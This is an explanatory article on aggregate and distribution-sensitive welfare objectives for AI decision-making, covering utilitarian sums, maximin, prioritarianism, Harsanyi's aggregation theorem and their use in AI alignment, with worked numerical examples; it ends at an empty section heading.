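# Aggregate and distributional welfare objectives for AI decision-making

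## What a welfare objective is

A welfare objective is a rule that ranks possible outcomes by how well people's lives go in them. Governments rely on such rules when they set taxes or ration medicine, often without writing them down. An AI system that decides for many people also needs one to choose among its options, because most of them leave some people better off and others worse off.

The rule for combining stakeholders' preferences can be a simple average. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) elicits from each stakeholder a set of weights on the features of an outcome, then averages the weights across stakeholders. A policy that scores outcomes by the averaged weights maximises the mean of the stakeholders' own scores. A fairness-aware rule could have replaced averaging, and might have sent hearts to different patients.

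### Welfare, and rules that combine it

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a person's life goes for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a gift to a development charity, which may be morally good and good for the people it reaches, while it remains an open question whether it does the giver any good. Welfare can be negative. Someone in unending agony, for example, may have a life that is worse for them than no life at all. One can assess welfare at a moment or over a whole life, and work on welfare objectives mostly uses the whole life. Philosophers disagree about what welfare consists in. Hedonists say pleasure and the absence of pain, desire theorists say getting what one wants, and objective-list theorists say a set of goods such as friendship and accomplishment. A rule for combining different people's welfare can work with any of these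 theories.

Economists usually call welfare "utility". Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, calls this a bad habit, because the word also names a number that only represents what a person prefers. The theory of choice under risk assigns these numbers so that a person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Suppose someone prefers one good hour for certain to an even chance of two good hours or none. If their utility for no hours is set at zero, their utility for two hours must be less than twice their utility for one, even if two hours do them exactly twice as much good. The difference between the two meanings matters for Harsanyi's theorem, a well-known argument for adding up people's welfare.

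A social welfare function combines everyone's welfare under each outcome into a single number, or at least ranks the outcomes. Somebody has to choose the function. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, observes that the US Constitution twice names the "general Welfare" as an aim but never defines it, so economists have had to conjecture their own functions. He says that his combine guesses about society's values, evidence on what people prefer, and a concern for tractable mathematics.

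Functions of this kind usually rank outcomes using only information about the welfare of the people in them, a restriction the economist Amartya Sen named welfarism. Freedom or a kept promise then counts only through its effect on someone's welfare. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, defend welfarism with Robert Goodin's idea that if one outcome is better than another, it should be better for at least one person. Otherwise, society risks making changes that help nobody.

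Someone who believes in rights can accept a ranking of outcomes, because ranking an outcome first doesn't commit them to bringing it about. Greaves argues in *Population axiology* that any plausible ethical theory contains such a ranking, though she notes some dissent. She adds that a theory can then include side constraints, which are limits on what may be done to people even when breaking them would lead to a better outcome. An AI system could likewise rank outcomes by welfare and still never take certain actions.

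### Five people, four outcomes

The table compares four outcomes for the same five people, always listed in the same order. Each number is one person's lifetime welfare, and zero marks a life that is neither better nor worse for the person than no life at all. The total is the sum of these numbers, and the mean is the total divided by the number of people. The median is the middle person's welfare when the five are ranked from worst off to best off, and the minimum is the welfare of the worst off. The highest figure in each column is in bold.

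| Outcome | Welfare of the five people | Total | Mean | Median | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 1, 2, 6, 7, 9 | 25 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Q | 0, 0, 6.1, 7, 9 | 22.1 | 4.42 | **6.1** | 0 |
| R | 0, 0, 0, 0, 40 | **40** | **8** | 0 | 0 |
| E | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | 22.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | **4.5** |

R has the highest total and mean, Q has the highest median, and E has the highest minimum. P comes second on all four measures, so no rule that maximizes one of them selects P.

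R has by far the most total welfare, and one person has all of it. Q is the same as P except that the two worst-off people have nothing, instead of three units between them, and the middle person has a tenth of a unit more. E gives everyone the same amount, but its total welfare is 2.5 units lower than P's.

Classical utilitarianism ranks outcomes by total welfare. Maximin ranks them by the welfare of the worst-off person, so it ties Q and R because both have someone at zero. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the next worst-off person, and then the next. The third worst-off person has 6.1 in Q and 0 in R, so leximin ranks Q higher. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, John Rawls endorsed leximin but applied it to primary goods, such as income and basic liberties, rather than to welfare.

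Total and mean are aggregate objectives because they depend on how much welfare there is and not on who has it. If P's 25 units were spread evenly, five to each person, the total and mean would stay the same, but the minimum would rise from 1 to 5 and the median would fall from 6 to 5. Minimum and median are distribution-sensitive objectives, meaning that they can rank one outcome above another with the same total and the same number of people because the welfare is spread differently. Such objectives need not favour equality, since the median ranks the even spread below P.

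An aggregate objective need not favour unequal incomes. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) point out in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* that indifference to how a fixed total of *welfare* is distributed does not imply indifference to how money is distributed, or to people's special needs. If an extra pound does more for a poor person than for a rich one, sharing money more equally raises total welfare.

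Many other rules are also sensitive to distribution. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) gives the example of Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them and so favours broad approval over polarised outcomes with the same sum. Prioritarian rules give a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is. *Optimal Voting* (2026) treats the mean, the minimum and the maximum as settings of one adjustable formula, the power mean.

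### More options, more disagreement

Many everyday choices would not reveal these differences. Suppose the only alternative to P is (1, 2, 5, 6, 8), in which three people lose a little and nobody gains. No rule ranks the alternative above P, so someone watching the decision-maker choose P could not tell which rule it was using.

If R becomes available, a decision-maker that maximises the total moves to it. The total rises from 25 to 40, while the median falls from 6 to 0 and the minimum from 1 to 0. Extra options can never lower a maximiser's result by its own measure, but they can lower anything the measure leaves out. A strong optimiser searches a great many options and can bring about the one it finds, so it will probably reach an outcome like R if one is feasible. A weaker decision-maker with the same rule might have stayed near P because it couldn't find or bring about anything with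 a higher total.

Scott Alexander's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) compares rival moral theories to train lines that share a stretch of track and then end up on opposite sides of the map. The theories agree that stealing from the poor is bad and giving to charity is good, because people built all of them around the same familiar cases. One of his examples of where they diverge is the creation and destruction of people. He thinks utilitarianism works fine while this is hard to do. If it becomes easy, utilitarianism splits into a version that favours births and a version that opposes them, and he finds both awful.

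Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, describes the same thing in statistical terms. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) examines how the correlation between a proxy and the true goal changes as optimisation gets stronger. If extreme values of the goal are common relative to extreme discrepancies between goal and proxy, optimising the proxy hard still advances the goal. As extreme discrepancies become relatively more common, the correlation falls to zero and can then turn negative, at which point further optimisation sets the goal back.

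When total welfare is used as a proxy for, say, minimum welfare, strong optimisation does not have to make the two rules select different outcomes. If an optimiser divides a fixed stock of goods among people who all benefit from them in the same way, with each extra unit helping a little less than the last, both rules select equal shares. They select different outcomes when the options include ones like R, where one person can get far more welfare from the available resources than anyone else can.

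### When the number of people can change

The same five people exist in P, Q, R and E, so the choice among them is a fixed-population choice. In such choices, total and mean welfare always rank the options the same way, because the mean is the total divided by the number of people, and dividing two totals by the same positive number does not change which is larger. A designer who faced only fixed populations could therefore treat the two as one objective.

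Variable-population choices change who exists or how many people do. Greaves gives the examples of having another child, saving the young (who may go on to have children) ahead of the old, and preventing climate change that would reduce the number of people the Earth can sustain. If a sixth person with welfare 3 is added to P and the other five are unaffected, the total rises from 25 to 28 and the mean falls from 5 to about 4.67, so the new outcome is better by the total rule and worse by the mean rule. A theory that ranks outcomes with different numbers of people is called a population axiology. A view about fixed populations does not settle which one to hold, because total, mean and several compromises between them all produce the same ranking when the number of people is constant.

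When population size varies, the total also needs a meaningful zero, which it didn't need when every outcome had the same number of people. If every outcome has five people, lowering everyone's number by 4 takes 20 off each total and changes no rankings. But P now totals 5 and its six-person version totals 4, so adding the sixth person makes the outcome worse instead of better. The mean drops by 4 in both cases, so its ranking of the two doesn't change. Zero is usually set at the point where a life becomes worth living. Where that point lies determines, for example, which lives count as barely worth living in the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that some huge population of such lives is better than a large population with excellent ones.

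An optimiser shaping the long-term future would face the trade-off between the number of lives and their quality on a very large scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) write in *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* that, on the total view, the ideal future might hold vast numbers of beings with comparatively low welfare, and a small population with very good lives would miss out on almost all the value. On some rival views, the opposite could be true.

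### Comparing one person with another

In the table, we assumed that a 6 for one person means the same as a 6 for another. This is a strong assumption, and different rules depend on different parts of it.

A comparison of levels is a judgement that one person is at least as well off as another, written *Wᵢ*(x) ≥ *Wⱼ*(y), where *Wᵢ*(x) is person *i*'s welfare in outcome x. A comparison of gains is a judgement of how the size of one person's gain or loss between two outcomes compares with the size of another's. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, explains that maximin requires comparisons of levels to identify who is worst off, while utilitarianism requires comparisons of gains to determine whether some people's gains outweigh other people's losses.

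We can check this with the four outcomes by subtracting 10 from the fifth person's number in each. If only gains are comparable between people, the new numbers represent the same situation, because each person's gains and losses between outcomes are unchanged. Every total falls by 10, so R still has the highest total. But the fifth person is now at −1 in P and Q, 30 in R and −5.5 in E, so the outcome with the highest minimum changes from E to R, and the one with the highest median changes from Q to E.

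Now go back to the original numbers and take the square root of every one. If only levels are comparable, this changes nothing real either, because anyone who was better off than someone else still is. The median still chooses Q and the minimum still chooses E. The total does not survive: the sums become roughly 10.5 for P, 8.1 for Q, 6.3 for R and 10.6 for E, and R goes from first to last. (Someone who takes the square root on purpose, to give the badly off more weight, has adopted a prioritarian rule.)

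Baccelli adds the caveat that comparing totals generally requires more than ranking the gains and losses by size. In the move from P to R, the fifth person gains 31 while the others lose 1, 2, 6 and 7, or 16 altogether. Knowing only that the gain is larger than each loss would not show that the total rises, because a gain of 8 would also be larger than each loss but well short of 16.

Few rules are available if only welfare levels can be compared. Blackorby and Bossert set out a theorem about rules that ignore people's names, prefer any outcome in which everyone is better off, and never change their rankings abruptly when welfare changes slightly. If such a rule compares only welfare levels, it must rank outcomes by the welfare of the person at one fixed position in the order from worst off to best off, such as the worst off or the best off. The median is the middle position when the number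 of people is odd. When the number is even, the usual practice of averaging the two middle people's welfare requires more than comparing levels. Leximin also compares only levels, but the theorem doesn't cover it because a slight change in welfare can abruptly change its rankings.

If welfare cannot be compared between people at all, the same kind of result leaves only dictatorships, which are rules that follow one named person's welfare whatever happens to the others. This is a version of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, and Sen showed that it still holds when each person's gains are measured on a private scale. Current theorists say one way around the theorem is to drop Arrow's requirement that the ranking of two outcomes depend only on people's welfare in those two. Baccelli accepts that non-dictatorial rules then exist but argues that dropping the requirement reintroduces some sort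 of interpersonal comparison.

It is less clear how to compare welfare between people. One method described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets the top and bottom of each person's scale at their most and least preferred outcomes. A person content with cheap food and a person satisfied only by caviar then count as equally well off when each gets what they want, which is not obviously fair.

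AI developers often have much less information. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports that when each annotator (a person who rates a model's answers) compares only one pair of responses, a population in which everyone is indifferent produces the same data as one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. A designer cannot tell from such data which response a more egalitarian rule favours. Under mild conditions, two comparisons from each annotator are enough.

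Even with richer data, someone has to choose the scale. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* scales each stakeholder's list of weights to the same vector length before averaging. An alternative is to make each list sum to one. Suppose one stakeholder puts all their weight on the first of two features and another splits theirs equally. After averaging, the first feature has about 2.4 times the weight of the second if the lists have equal vector lengths, and 3 times if they have equal sums.

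## The argument for maximising the sum of welfare

Classical utilitarians ranked outcomes by total welfare long before anyone gave an argument for adding welfare up. Jeremy Bentham's method was to sum the good and bad that an act does to each person and take the balance. Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Bentham never tried to justify summing in particular. The economist John Harsanyi opened *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) by conceding that the naive version, a sum of quantities that intuition can measure and compare, had not withstood its critics. He then gave the sum a new basis in the theory of choice under risk, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had recently developed. According to Mongin and Pivato's *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty* (2018),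 economists took some time to recognise what he had done.

### From gambles to a sum

Harsanyi's theorem concerns a fixed group of people and a set of prospects. A prospect assigns a probability to each possible outcome, as a coin toss does. There are three premises:

1. For each person, the ranking of prospects by how good they are for that person obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The social ranking, which orders prospects by how good they are overall, obeys the same axioms.
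3. If two prospects are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall. A stronger version adds that a prospect is better overall if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. Economists call this premise ex ante Pareto, because it applies before anyone knows how the gamble turns out.

The axioms require a ranking to compare every pair of prospects and to be transitive. Mixing each of two prospects with the same chance of a third must not change their order. No outcome may be so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs every gain. Any ranking that obeys these axioms orders prospects by expected utility, for some choice of utilities.

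Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that uses almost no mathematics. Take two people, Ann and Bob, and give each one's worst outcome a utility of 0 and best outcome a utility of 1. An outcome in between has utility p if it is exactly as good for that person as a gamble with probability p of their best outcome and otherwise their worst. Suppose a certain job has utility 0.6 for Ann and a certain house has utility 0.5 for Bob. The social scale runs from 0, when both have their worst outcome, to 1, when both have their best.

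Now compare two ways of using a fair coin. In the first, heads gives Ann the job and Bob the house, and tails gives both of them their worst outcome. In the second, heads gives Ann the job and Bob his worst outcome, while tails gives Bob the house and Ann her worst. Either way Ann has an even chance of the job and Bob an even chance of the house, so by the third premise the two prospects are equally good overall. By the second premise, the social value of each prospect is the average of its two possible outcomes. Writing *V* for social value and doubling both sides gives

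*V*(job, house) + 0 = *V*(job, worst) + *V*(worst, house).

The addition comes from this step. In *V*(job, worst), Bob has his worst outcome regardless, so only Ann's interests count, and for her the job is as good as a 0.6 chance of her best outcome. *V*(job, worst) is therefore 0.6 times a weight, which is the social value of Ann having her best outcome while Bob has his worst. The same reasoning gives 0.5 times a weight for Bob. For more people, Mongin (1994) states the result as *u* = Σ *aᵢuᵢ* + *b*, where *u* is social utility, *uᵢ* is person *i*'s utility, *aᵢ* is that person's weight and *b* is a constant. The stronger Pareto premise makes every weight positive, whereas Harsanyi's original version, which covers only indifference, also allows zero and negative weights.

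These three premises do not make the weights equal. A ranking that counted Ann's utility a thousand times as heavily as Bob's would satisfy all of them. Harsanyi also needs a symmetry premise, that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. Let *f* and *g* give Ann's and Bob's weighted utility at each level of welfare. Swapping their levels must leave the sum unchanged, so *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*) = *f*(*y*) + *g*(*x*) for any two levels *x* and *y*. It follows that *f* and *g* differ only by a constant, which does not affect the ranking, so the same function can be used for everyone. Unlike the rest of the theorem, the symmetry premise requires comparing welfare levels between people.

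Because the group of people is fixed, the theorem supports the mean as much as the total.

### Choosing without knowing who one will be

Harsanyi first sketched a second argument in 1953. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, Harsanyi (1975) proposes that people judge morally when they choose between societies as if they had an equal chance of taking anyone's place. Rich capitalists who favour capitalism because it suits the rich are not choosing this way, and most of us would doubt that they are making a moral judgement. The chooser must also imagine having each person's tastes, so whether students should eat a lot of fish depends on whether the students like fish. If the chooser also maximises expected utility, the best society is the one with the highest average utility.

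Of the previous section's four outcomes for five people, R has the highest mean, with one person at welfare 40 and the other four at 0. A chooser who maximises expected welfare must therefore take R, with its four-in-five chance of welfare 0, over P, where everyone has at least 1.

John Rawls also asked what people would choose from behind a veil of ignorance, but he thought they would choose by maximin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, he held that maximin is rational under three conditions. There is little basis for estimating probabilities, people can live with the guaranteed minimum and care relatively little about exceeding it, and the alternatives include outcomes they could not accept. Rawls later said that the first condition plays only a minor role. The choice is also permanent, and it settles the background to all later choices. He denied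 that choosing by maximin makes people timid, because people who buy health insurance need not be timid, and even a keen gambler has reason to avoid being born into a society that forbids gambling.

Harsanyi replied with the example of a choice between a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago, which you would have to reach by plane. The plane might crash, so under maximin you should stay in New York, however small the risk and however much better the Chicago job. Harsanyi argues that following maximin in effect means treating the worst case as nearly certain. He adds that the equal chances behind the veil can simply express the principle that everyone's interests have the same weight, so they need not be an estimate of anything.

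The plane example is a weaker objection to Rawls than it looks, because he agreed that maximin is usually a bad rule and defended it only for the choice behind the veil of ignorance. Harsanyi's further point is that someone who maximises expected utility can assign an extremely low utility to a life without freedom of conscience, and so give up a great deal to avoid it, but cannot refuse every trade. If one person in a society of a million has an intolerable life, the chooser has a one-in-a-million chance of being that person, and a large enough gain for everyone else will outweigh that risk. Rawls and Harsanyi disagree about whether to accept such a trade, and the veil of ignorance doesn't settle the question.

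### A kidney and a coin

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond attacked the second premise with a case about one indivisible good. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, tell it with a donated kidney and two patients who need it equally, would gain equally from it and have waited equally long. Many people think the doctor should toss a coin. Give a patient utility 1 for receiving the kidney and 0 for going without:

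| Choice | If heads | If tails | Expected sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toss a coin | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 1 | 1 |
| Give it to Ann | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 1, Bob 0 | 1 |

The sum is 1 however the coin lands, so the theorem implies that the toss is no better than giving Ann the kidney. The problem comes from applying expected utility theory to the social ranking, because any ranking that obeys the theory must treat two prospects as equally good if their outcomes are equally good whatever happens. The Pareto premise does not rank the two options, since the toss is better for Bob and worse for Ann.

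Still, if outcomes record only who has the kidney, ranking the toss higher means that the doctor never gives Ann the kidney. When the coin lands heads, the doctor has to choose between giving it to her and tossing again, and the same ranking puts another toss first every time.

John Broome answers by describing the outcomes more fully. "Ann wins a fair toss" and "Ann gets the kidney without a toss" are different outcomes, and in the second Bob suffers an unfairness that we can count as a loss to him. The sum then favours holding the toss but gives no reason to repeat it. Bradley and Stefánsson agree that outcomes need careful description, but they doubt that this alone solves the problem, since someone still has to say which descriptions capture the judgement without leading to contradictions. In practice, a system that adds up recorded benefits, such as years of life, does not count unfairness,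 so it will skip the toss if holding it lowers the total at all.

Their own solution drops standard expected utility theory for the patients as well as for the planner. If people value chances themselves, a 50% chance of a kidney can be worth more than half the value of getting one. Suppose a kidney is worth 1 to each of two patients and a 50% chance of it is worth 0.6. Tossing a coin then gives a total of 1.2, while giving the kidney directly to one patient gives 1. The planner can still add up the patients' welfare, but Harsanyi's theorem no longer justifies doing so.

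The Pareto premise runs into difficulties when people disagree about facts. Suppose Ann and Bob each bet their savings on a chess match against each other because each is sure of winning. Both prefer playing to not playing, but one of them will be ruined. Greaves reports an argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people's tastes deserve deference but their factual beliefs do not. A planner can avoid the problem by asking what is good for each person and using the same probabilities for everyone.

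That repair does not address concerns about equality. In the proof above, the first use of the coin leaves Ann and Bob both doing fairly well or both doing badly, while the second always leaves one of them doing badly and the other doing better. Someone who thinks equality matters in itself will deny that the two uses are equally good. Some prioritarians also reject the premise, because a gamble can raise everyone's expected welfare and still be certain to leave someone badly off.

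### What the sum is a sum of

Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that even if all of Harsanyi's premises are true, his argument does not establish utilitarianism, because utilities derived from preferences between gambles need not be proportional to welfare.

If each person's utility is the square root of their welfare, two people with welfare 5 each have a combined utility of about 4.5, while one at 10 and one at 0 have about 3.2, although total welfare is 10 in both cases. This ranking is prioritarian, yet it satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises, including symmetry. In the earlier table, taking square roots moved first place from R, where one person has everything, to E, where everyone has the same. A designer who accepts the whole theorem therefore still doesn't know whether a decision-maker should bring about R or E.

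The theorem does rule out maximin, which depends only on the welfare of the worst-off person, and the median, which depends only on the welfare of the person in the middle, because neither counts a gain to someone else alone as an improvement. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain that it also links the value of risk for one person to the value of equality between people. If an even chance of welfare 10 or nothing is exactly as good for a person as 5 for certain, the social ranking must be indifferent to how a fixed total of welfare is spread. If the certain 5 is better, the social ranking must favour the worse off.

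Harsanyi thought that gambles reveal how much things matter to people. He argued that someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 must care at least a thousand times as much about the $1,000 as about the $5. But this assumes that gambles measure the strength of a person's interest, which is the claim Sen denied.

One could instead argue directly that a prospect is better for someone whenever it has higher expected welfare, a claim known as Bernoulli's hypothesis. This is hard to believe at first sight, because it implies that an even chance of doubling your lifetime welfare or losing all of it is as good for you as keeping what you have. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk defend it indirectly by suggesting that, given symmetry, one attitude to risk must be right for everybody, and that risk neutrality seems the least arbitrary. This defence is suggestive at best, since the shared attitude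 could just as well be mild caution.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) take the utilitarian ranking of riskless outcomes and assume that one can extend it to gambles while keeping Harsanyi's conditions. The sum in Harsanyi's theorem is then a weighted version of the utilitarian sum. Someone who thinks caution about welfare is correct can reject this assumption, because if caution is correct, no such extension exists.

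Greaves thinks the dispute is mostly about words. People knew what it meant for one life to go better than another, but she argues that "how much better" had no settled meaning before decision theory. It was like asking whether one box is twice the size of another without saying whether size means volume or height. In her view, Harsanyi chose one measure, and there was no independent quantity that he failed to capture.

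She may be right about the word, but the choice of measure still matters. Health economists sometimes measure welfare without gambles, by asking how many years in a given state of health are as good as one year in good health. If this method and Harsanyi's give different numbers for the same patients, the treatment with the largest sum can depend on which method is used.

### The separateness of persons

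Rawls's best-known objection to utilitarianism is that it "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". One person may sensibly accept a painful hour at the dentist to avoid months of toothache, since the same person has both the pain and the relief. Adding up welfare extends this reasoning to a case where Ann has the pain and Bob has the relief. Robert Nozick went further, arguing that there are only separate people, with no social being that suffers the loss and enjoys the gain. He concluded that there are side constraints on using some people for the benefit of others.

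Rawls thought that favouring people because they gain more treats the others as mere means. Harsanyi tests this objection with the case of a doctor who has enough antibiotic for only one of two pneumonia patients. One is otherwise healthy and would recover fully, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Under maximin, the doctor gives the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off. A doctor maximising the sum of welfare gives it to the otherwise healthy patient. Harsanyi replies to Rawls that nobody is using the cancer patient's body or property, and that the patient had no prior claim to the drug. If losing out is enough to make someone a mere means, then maximin also treats the otherwise healthy patient as a mere means, and that patient loses far more.

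This seems right about the antibiotic. It does not cover cases where a larger sum requires taking something that already belongs to someone, such as an organ. Nozick's side constraints forbid taking it, even to increase the sum.

Utilitarians also deny that they imagine society as one big person. Harsanyi's Pareto premise makes social value depend only on what is good for each individual, and symmetry gives everybody equal weight. They can add that every rule for ranking outcomes sometimes imposes a loss on one person for the sake of another. Leximin does so whenever it requires taking a great deal from the well off to give a little to the worst off.

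The remaining objection is a doubt about the link between risk and inequality. Ann might reasonably prefer an even chance of welfare 10 or nothing to a certain 4. It does not obviously follow that giving Ann 10 and Bob nothing is better than giving them 4 each, since Bob then has only the loss. According to Bench-Capon (2018), an egalitarian wants the value of giving someone more to diminish faster for the planner than for the recipient. This is inconsistent with the theorem's premises, so anyone who wants it has to give up one of them, most likely the Pareto premise or expected utility for the social ranking.

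### Why a sum-maximiser often shares equally

In ordinary cases these disputes can matter less than expected, because resources have diminishing returns. Suppose a person's first £10,000 adds 10 units of welfare, the second adds 6, the third 4 and the fourth 1. Dividing £40,000 equally between Ann and Bob yields 32 units. Giving one £30,000 and the other £10,000 yields 30, and giving everything to one yields 21. How strongly maximising the sum favours equality depends on how fast the returns fall, and d’Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, note that thoroughly rational observers can disagree completely about that.

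This result depends on Ann and Bob gaining equally from money. If Bob has an illness that halves what he gains from money, the equal split yields a total welfare of 24, while the division that maximises the sum gives Ann £30,000 and Bob £10,000, for a total of 25. Bob gets less money because he is ill. Maximising the sum means dividing money so that the last pound adds the same welfare for each person, which produces equal shares only when people gain from money in the same way.

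A planner who cannot tell people apart can have a reason to treat them equally. Suppose the planner knows that one of the two has the illness but not which one. The equal split still yields 24. The uneven split yields 25 if the larger share goes to the healthy person and 20 if it goes to the ill one, an average of 22.5. The equal split is therefore better on average, but only until the planner learns who is ill. An AI system with detailed knowledge of each person could be much less egalitarian than a government following the same rule.

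Equal shares also fail to maximise total welfare when returns rise before they fall. For example, splitting one course of antibiotics between two patients may cure neither. If one being's returns hardly diminish, a sum-maximiser keeps giving to it long after everyone else has stopped receiving anything.

### Harsanyi in AI alignment

The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. It argues against adding a term for equality to a friendly AI's utility function, on the grounds that the axioms are more trustworthy than the intuition behind such a term. The argument has force against a bonus for equal *utilities*, but a sum of utilities can still favour equal welfare, as the square-root example shows. The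 post also warns that intuitions about distributing goodness may not carry over to utility.

More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) cite Harsanyi in *The Sign Estimator* to justify training language models towards the average utility of their users. The average is attractive because it reflects how much each user gains or loses. If 70% of users gain 1 unit from an answer and 30% lose 10, the average is −2.3, which counts against the answer, whereas ordinary preference training can still favour it.

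Harsanyi's premise about the social ranking is the easiest to meet in this setting, since a system that successfully maximises an expected score satisfies it by construction. His premise about individual utilities is more doubtful, because the users' utilities come from choices between pairs of answers, not between gambles. The model of Aouad and colleagues treats those choices as partly random, with the same amount of randomness for everyone, so a user who picks one answer 95% of the time counts as having about three times as much at stake as a user who picks it 73% of the time. A careful user with a mild preference can then outweigh a distracted user with a strong one. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't support this common scale, because it leaves the weights open.

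A user's choice between two answers may also be a poor guide to the user's welfare, for instance if one answer is flattering but wrong. The Pareto premise covers everyone a decision affects, but an average over users leaves out people who never used the system, such as someone a user asked it to help deceive.

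## Objectives that count who gets the welfare

A decision-maker that maximises total welfare picks R, where one person has 40 units and four people have none. Several well-known rules pick E instead, where all five people have 4.5. The table scores the same four outcomes by total welfare and by four of those rules. *wᵢ* is person *i*'s welfare, and *w*₍₁₎, *w*₍₂₎ and so on are the same numbers sorted from lowest to highest. The highest score in each row is in bold.

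| Rule | Score | P (1, 2, 6, 7, 9) | Q (0, 0, 6.1, 7, 9) | R (0, 0, 0, 0, 40) | E (4.5 each) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total | Σ *wᵢ* | 25 | 22.1 | **40** | 22.5 |
| Prioritarian, with square roots | Σ √*wᵢ* | 10.51 | 8.12 | 6.32 | **10.61** |
| Maximin | *w*₍₁₎ | 1 | 0 | 0 | **4.5** |
| Generalised Gini, with weights 5 to 1 | 5*w*₍₁₎ + 4*w*₍₂₎ + 3*w*₍₃₎ + 2*w*₍₄₎ + *w*₍₅₎ | 54 | 41.3 | 40 | **67.5** |
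| Nash welfare | *w*₁ × *w*₂ × … × *w*₅ | 756 | 0 | 0 | **1,845** |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) defines prioritarianism as ranking outcomes by

*g*(*w*₁) + *g*(*w*₂) + … + *g*(*wₙ*),

where *g* is a curve that always rises but gets flatter as it goes. With square roots, raising someone from 1 to 2 adds 0.41 to the score, while raising someone from 8 to 9 adds 0.17. Every curve of this shape gives a different rule, so prioritarianism is a family of rules.

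All four distribution-sensitive rules in the table choose E, but they differ in how much total welfare they would give up for equality. We can compare them by how low the equal level in E could fall before each rule switched to P. This break-even level is P's "equally distributed equivalent", the level that would be exactly as good as P if everyone had it. It is about 4.42 for the square-root rule, which therefore only just favors E, about 3.76 for Nash welfare, 3.6 for the rank weights and 1 for maximin.

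Three properties separate the rules. The Pigou-Dalton principle holds that moving welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if it narrows the gap between them and causes no other loss. If the person at 9 in P loses one unit and the person at 2 gains one, the total stays at 25 but the square-root score rises from 10.51 to 10.66. Separability means that people whose welfare is the same in two outcomes don't affect which outcome is better. Continuity means that a very small change in welfare never reverses a clear preference. Among rules under which people's identities don't matter and any gain to someone is an improvement if nobody loses, only prioritarian ones have all three properties.

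### Priority without equality

*Equality or Priority?* (Parfit, 1995) distinguishes two reasons for helping the worse off. Egalitarians, in Parfit's sense, think it is bad in itself that some people are worse off than others. Prioritarians think benefits matter more when they go to people with low welfare, and that how one person's welfare compares with another's doesn't matter in itself. Parfit's analogy is that people at high altitudes find it harder to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down.

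He takes an example from Thomas Nagel, who imagines having one healthy child and one with a painful handicap. Moving to a city would give the children welfare levels of 20 and 10, because the second child could get special treatment there. Moving to a suburb would give them 25 and 9. Total welfare is higher in the suburb, by 34 to 30. An egalitarian might choose the city because the gap is smaller there, and a prioritarian might choose it because the second child is badly off. But the prioritarian would have to give the worse off fairly strong priority. The sum of the square roots is still higher in the suburb, by 8 to 7.63, and so is the Nash product, by 225 to 200.

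Inequality can also be bad because of its effects, such as envy or some people's power over others. To set these effects aside, Parfit imagines a world in two halves that don't know of each other, with one half at 100 and the other at 200. Someone who would prefer everyone to be at 140 must think either that the inequality itself is bad or that the people at 100 have a stronger claim to benefits.

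Parfit's main worry about egalitarianism is the levelling down objection. If inequality is bad in itself, removing it is an improvement in one way, however it happens. On this view, blinding everyone who can see would make the world better in one way, even though it would not help the blind. Most egalitarians reply that they also value welfare, so they would think the change worse overall. Parfit (2012) thinks this reply is not enough, because a moral theory can also be wrong about which facts make an outcome better.

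Larry Temkin, an egalitarian, questions the objection's assumption that nothing can be better in any way unless it is better for someone. Suppose a woman can conceive a child now whose life will be barely worth living, or wait and conceive a different child who will be happy. Having the first child is worse, but not for that child, who would otherwise not exist. This example gives a reason to doubt the assumption, but a person could reject the assumption and still see nothing good in blinding people.

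This dispute is about reasons, and an AI system's choices might not reveal which reason its designers had. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any prioritarian ranking can be rewritten as total welfare minus a penalty for inequality. For the square-root rule, one suitable penalty subtracts 2.9 from P's total of 25, leaving 22.1; 32 from R's 40, leaving 8; and nothing from E's 22.5. The three outcomes stay in the same order as before.

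Designers who choose their own inequality penalty have to be more careful. If the score is total welfare minus four times the gap between the best off and the worst off, P gets −7. An outcome in which all five people have nothing gets 0, so a system with this objective would reduce everyone to zero rather than choose P. A prioritarian sum cannot lead to this, because lowering anyone's welfare always lowers the score.

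### Absolute priority for the worst off

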